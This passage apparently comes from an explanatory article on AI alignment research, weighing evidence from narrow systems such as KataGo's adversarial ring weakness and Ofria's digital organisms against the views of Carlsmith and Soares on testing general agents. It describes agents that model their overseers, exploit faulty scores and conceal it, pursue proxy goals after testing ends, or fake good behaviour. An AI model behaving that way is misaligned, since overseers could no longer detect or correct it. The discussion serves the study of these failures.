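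More varied training fixes failures that come from limited data, but the amount that was enough differed between games, so those amounts are a poor guide to how much a general agent needs. Carlsmith adds that some inputs are unavailable even when they would be safe. For example, nobody can yet show an agent a world in which someone really has cured cancer. Safe tests also become scarcer as an agent becomes more capable, because it has dangerous options in more situations.

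It is hard to tell whether the ring weakness would carry over to general agents. Self-play may explain why KataGo never learned to judge rings, but finding the attack took optimisation by an adversary. There would be more reason to expect the weakness elsewhere if it remained in a strong program trained against varied opponents.

Some failures can occur only in a system that models its overseers, so only such a system can provide direct evidence about them. Narrow systems can still provide a comparison. Selection alone made Ofria's digital organisms look deceptive, so similar behaviour in a general agent is not enough to show that the agent intended to deceive.

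The categories also interact. An agent that models its overseers could exploit a faulty score and conceal it, or pursue a proxy goal only after testing had ended. Narrow systems have also exploited faulty scores and pursued proxy goals, but researchers detected this because the systems could not hide it. General agents may therefore fail in the same ways without being detectable by the same methods.

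Researchers still disagree about whether tests on general agents can fill this gap. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful, because researchers can run an AI system on an enormous range of safe inputs, at computer speed, and record how its behaviour changes with each change in training. He argues that if they can also prevent it from faking good behaviour, they can use safe inputs to study the kinds of transition that will later matter on dangerous ones. Soares expects AI systems to keep improving on such measures before the sharp left turn, and thinks the improvement will create a false sense of security. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI systems pass certain capability thresholds without the turn, though he cannot yet specify the thresholds.
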